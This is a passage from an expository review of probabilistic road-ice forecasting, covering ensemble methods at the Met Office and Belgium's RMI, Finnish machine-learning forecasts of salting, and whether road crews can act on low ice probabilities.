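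The Met Office has also tried smoothing. Jordan and colleagues' backup slides show a small distribution placed around each of the 18 members, much as in BMA. Road temperature follows a skewed normal curve, and water depth follows either that or a gamma curve, depending on whether the road is wet. Adding up the distributions gives some probability to combinations that no member shows, including a cold, wet road. The slides cover one site on one day, which is too little to tell whether the resulting ice probabilities are calibrated.

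Belgium's Royal Meteorological Institute has used a small ensemble in its daily road forecasts since the winter of 2022–23. It runs one road model with input from five weather forecasts, one of which its forecasters choose and adjust (Van den Bergh, Dehenauw and Termonia, 2024, *Ensemble Forecast Implementation in the RMI Road Weather Forecasting System*). Road agencies see a single temperature forecast with an uncertainty band, not a probability of ice. This is a reasonable choice, because counting five members can't give a probability between 0 and 20%, but an agency that acts at 5% can't tell from the band whether that threshold has been reached.

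In December 2023 and January 2024, the average of the five runs predicted the night's lowest road temperature with a typical error of 0.87 °C, compared with 0.94 to 1.15 °C for the single runs. For road temperatures below 0 °C, Van den Bergh and colleagues found that the ensemble had higher economic value than the individual forecasts for users with small and large cost-loss ratios. As in Richardson's example, they chose the best threshold for each user afterwards. They had not yet tested forecasts of slippery roads. Reyniers, Bonnefoy and colleagues (2026) report in *From Radar Observations to Renewable Energy* that by May 2026 the road model was running every hour for 155 stations.

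*Probabilistic forecasts of winter road maintenance operations based on machine learning* (Kämäräinen, Haikonen and Tuhkalainen, 2024) directly forecasts the hourly probability of salting and snow removal in Finland. The forecasts help with planning crews and trucks, but the probability of salting is not the probability of ice, because a cautious crew salts on many nights without ice.

### Whether people can use low probabilities

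A common objection is that users will misread a 9% chance of ice or treat it as zero. *An Analysis of the Communication of Winter Road Hazards* (Dufort, Reeves and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 99 US National Weather Service forecasters in the winter of 2023–24. The forecasters slightly preferred probabilistic tools for road hazards but expected users to have trouble interpreting them. The survey did not measure how users behave.

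Studies of users are more encouraging. Dufort and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Ripberger and others, which found that the public can generally understand probability forecasts and makes better decisions with them, though people may struggle to relate the numbers to their own situation. The Met Office reached a similar conclusion from 25 years of research, according to WMO's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026). These findings concern probability forecasts in general and don't establish whether people treat 2% and 9% differently, as a crew with a 5% threshold must.

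A road service can agree with its forecaster before the winter on the probability at which it will act, so that nobody has to decide at midnight what to do about a 9% chance of ice. *Decision Guidance with Probabilistic Road Forecasts* (Odbert and Shapland, 2018) proposed a graded version for the UK, with four responses: no action, consulting a meteorologist, warning signs and treating the road. The response depends on both the probability of ice and the probability that ice would cause harm at that place and time. In a Norfolk case, the single forecast was a minimum road temperature of 3 °C, which would normally mean no action. The probability of freezing was 10%, however, and the suggested response was "Be ready".

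In another case, in Herefordshire, the single forecast was 0.5 °C and the probability of freezing was 0%. The suggestion on the slide was "No treatment?" Calibrating that 0% well matters more than how it is presented, because under a fixed probability threshold, a wrong 0% would leave the road untreated without anyone looking at the temperature.

Someone must also be allowed to give advice based on an agreed threshold. US National Weather Service rules put guidance on road treatment outside its forecasters' role, so American road agencies have to apply their own cost-loss ratio or pay a private forecaster to do it.
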